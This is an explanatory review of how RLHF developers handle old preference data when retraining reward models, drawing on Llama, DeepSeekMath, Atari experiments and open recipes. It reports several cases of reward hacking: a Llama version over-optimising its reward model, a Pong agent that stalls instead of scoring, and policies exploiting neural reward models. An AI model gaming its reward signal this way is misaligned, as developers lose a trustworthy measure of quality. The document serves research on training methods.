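| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Adding October's batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch from 57.2% to 72.1%, but did not improve accuracy on November's. Some of this gain may come from features that a batch's training and test pairs share, such as annotators, rather than from new kinds of response. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, the pattern was similar but weaker, and the newest reward model got 63–67% of comparisons right in every batch.

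The reward model's accuracy on old batches remained stable as new batches arrived. Nie and colleagues attribute this to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible, so that labels from different months did not contradict each other. If outdated labels or a misspecified reward model had forced a serious compromise between the batches, accuracy on some batches should have fallen.

A reward model that keeps training on September's comparisons should keep predicting them, so a model trained on December's batch alone would be a more informative test. If that model were less accurate than the pooled model on the earlier batches, this would confirm that training on only the latest batch causes forgetting. If it beat the pooled model's 74.2% accuracy on December's batch, this would suggest that the older comparisons were lowering the pooled model's accuracy. Meta had the labels to run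 this test, but the published comparison includes only pooled models.

Pooling also didn't prevent overoptimisation. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team then capped win rates under the reward models at 65%, with a target of 60%.

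Version 12 also used too many emojis. In response, the team changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data for versions 13 to 15. Comparisons from before this change may favor emojis that the new guidelines discourage. The four batches in the table end in December 2024, so they may not show how consistent the earlier labels are with those collected after the change.

### A window for Atari and replay for mathematics

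In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to choose between video clips one to two seconds long. Their general method fits the reward model to all comparisons collected so far, but for Atari they kept only the last 3,000 so that new comparisons would have enough influence when the total became large.

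The window held the most recent 3,000 labels, so at the end of training the reward model still had more than half of the 5,500 collected. Labelling was much faster early in training, and on the planned schedule the last 3,000 labels would go back to somewhere in the first fifth of the run. The window therefore mostly removed comparisons of very weak play. The reward model was trained continuously without being restarted, so the dropped labels could still influence it through its parameters.

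Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when people give all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on endlessly. The result supports collecting new labels during training, but it doesn't show how many of the most recent labels to keep, because the researchers didn't vary that number.

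DeepSeek used replay to update the reward model for *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a mathematics model, with 10% of the training data coming from earlier rounds. The labels came from a rule that checked whether the final answer was correct, so they could not go out of date as human preferences can. DeepSeek ran two rounds, and performance improved most in the first. The improvement reflects both the new reward model and further policy training, so it doesn't show how much the old examples contributed or whether 10% was a good share.

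### When the policy learns only from its predecessor

The clearest report of harm from discarding old data concerns the policy, in this case Llama 2's chat model, rather than the reward model. Up to and including version 3 of the chat model, Meta used only the previous version's responses in one step of training. The previous version wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the new version learned to imitate it. Version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines.

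Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports considerable improvements and says that this solved the problem, but gives no figures. Meta had noticed the decline in rhyming by reading outputs, not by running a benchmark. Later versions also had newer reward models and a new technique for following instructions throughout a conversation, so the old answers may not account for all of the improvement.

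Research on model collapse applies better to this case than to reward models. Each new policy learned from text its predecessor had generated, so it could lose a skill that the chosen answers rarely showed. The main difference from the collapse experiments is that the reward model selected the answers. Selection can remove bad answers, but it can also speed up the loss of a skill that the reward model scores too low.

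The decline in rhyming isn't evidence that training a reward model on only the latest data would damage it, because Meta pooled its helpfulness comparisons across rounds. To fix the decline, Meta trained the policy on only the top-scoring old answers rather than all of them, which avoids teaching it to imitate weak ones.

### Evidence for fresh policy data

In another study, recent prompts worked better for training the policy. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier models. In tests with real users, the policy trained on recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth. Both policies wrote their own responses during training, so the result applies to old conversations used as prompts, not to old comparisons used to train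 the reward model.

*DeepSeekMath* also compares fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the model as it trains. The two methods did about equally well at first, when the model being trained was still similar to the initial one, but the second did clearly better later. Both methods used a rule to check answers, so differences between reward models can't explain the result.

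Developers don't always replace all the policy data. Nie and colleagues rebuilt one dataset for every version by choosing the best responses to recent user prompts, but they also kept data from Llama 3.1's original training to preserve general abilities. How much old policy data to keep therefore depends partly on whether the newest data cover everything the model should be able to do.

The resources needed to collect new data also matter. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) studies the reuse of a policy's old attempts at mathematics, search and image-reasoning tasks with fixed, checkable rewards. Search requires the most resources because the model has to interact with its environment for every new attempt. The experiments include runs that replace old attempts with more fresh ones, to test whether extra data alone could explain any benefit of reuse. A similar control would make published recipes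 for retraining reward models much more informative.

### Open recipes and loops without a reward model

Some open recipes list exactly which comparisons they use. They reuse old datasets freely, but mostly combine data from different sources rather than from successive rounds of collecting preferences and retraining.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) trains reward models on two collections of preference data. One has 270,000 comparisons of responses from many models, labelled by GPT-4o. The other, called Skywork, has 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets. Training on both in full worked better than training on either alone or on a subsample of the two. This supports keeping more data when the sources are compatible. However, neither collection contains responses from a policy that had learned to exploit a reward model trained on the other, so the result doesn't cover the main difficulty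 of a retraining loop.

Other recipes weight their sources or choose them by subject. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses about 420,000 pairs, of which 19% come from Skywork, but Skywork makes up 62.5% of the training examples for the larger of its two models. *Think Twice* (2025) combines Skywork with HelpSteer3, a newer preference dataset, and separate sets for code and mathematics. Both select data by where the comparisons came from and what they cover. Developers could treat the rounds of their own loop the same way and give a reliable old batch more weight than a poor new one.

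Groups without the money for repeated human labelling can use a preference model instead. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) train one on open datasets and use it in place of human raters over several rounds of policy training. Pooling more labels from a fixed AI judge like this one won't correct its biases.

When a program can check the answer, developers can train without a learned reward model and so avoid deciding whether to keep earlier preference data. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did this for R1-Zero, a reasoning model, using rules to reward accuracy and format. DeepSeek had found that policies could exploit neural reward models in large-scale training. It also considered the need for retraining a drawback of reward models that score each step of an answer. No such rules exist for tone, tact or the quality of an open-ended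 conversation, so developers who train for these qualities still have to decide what to do with their old comparisons.
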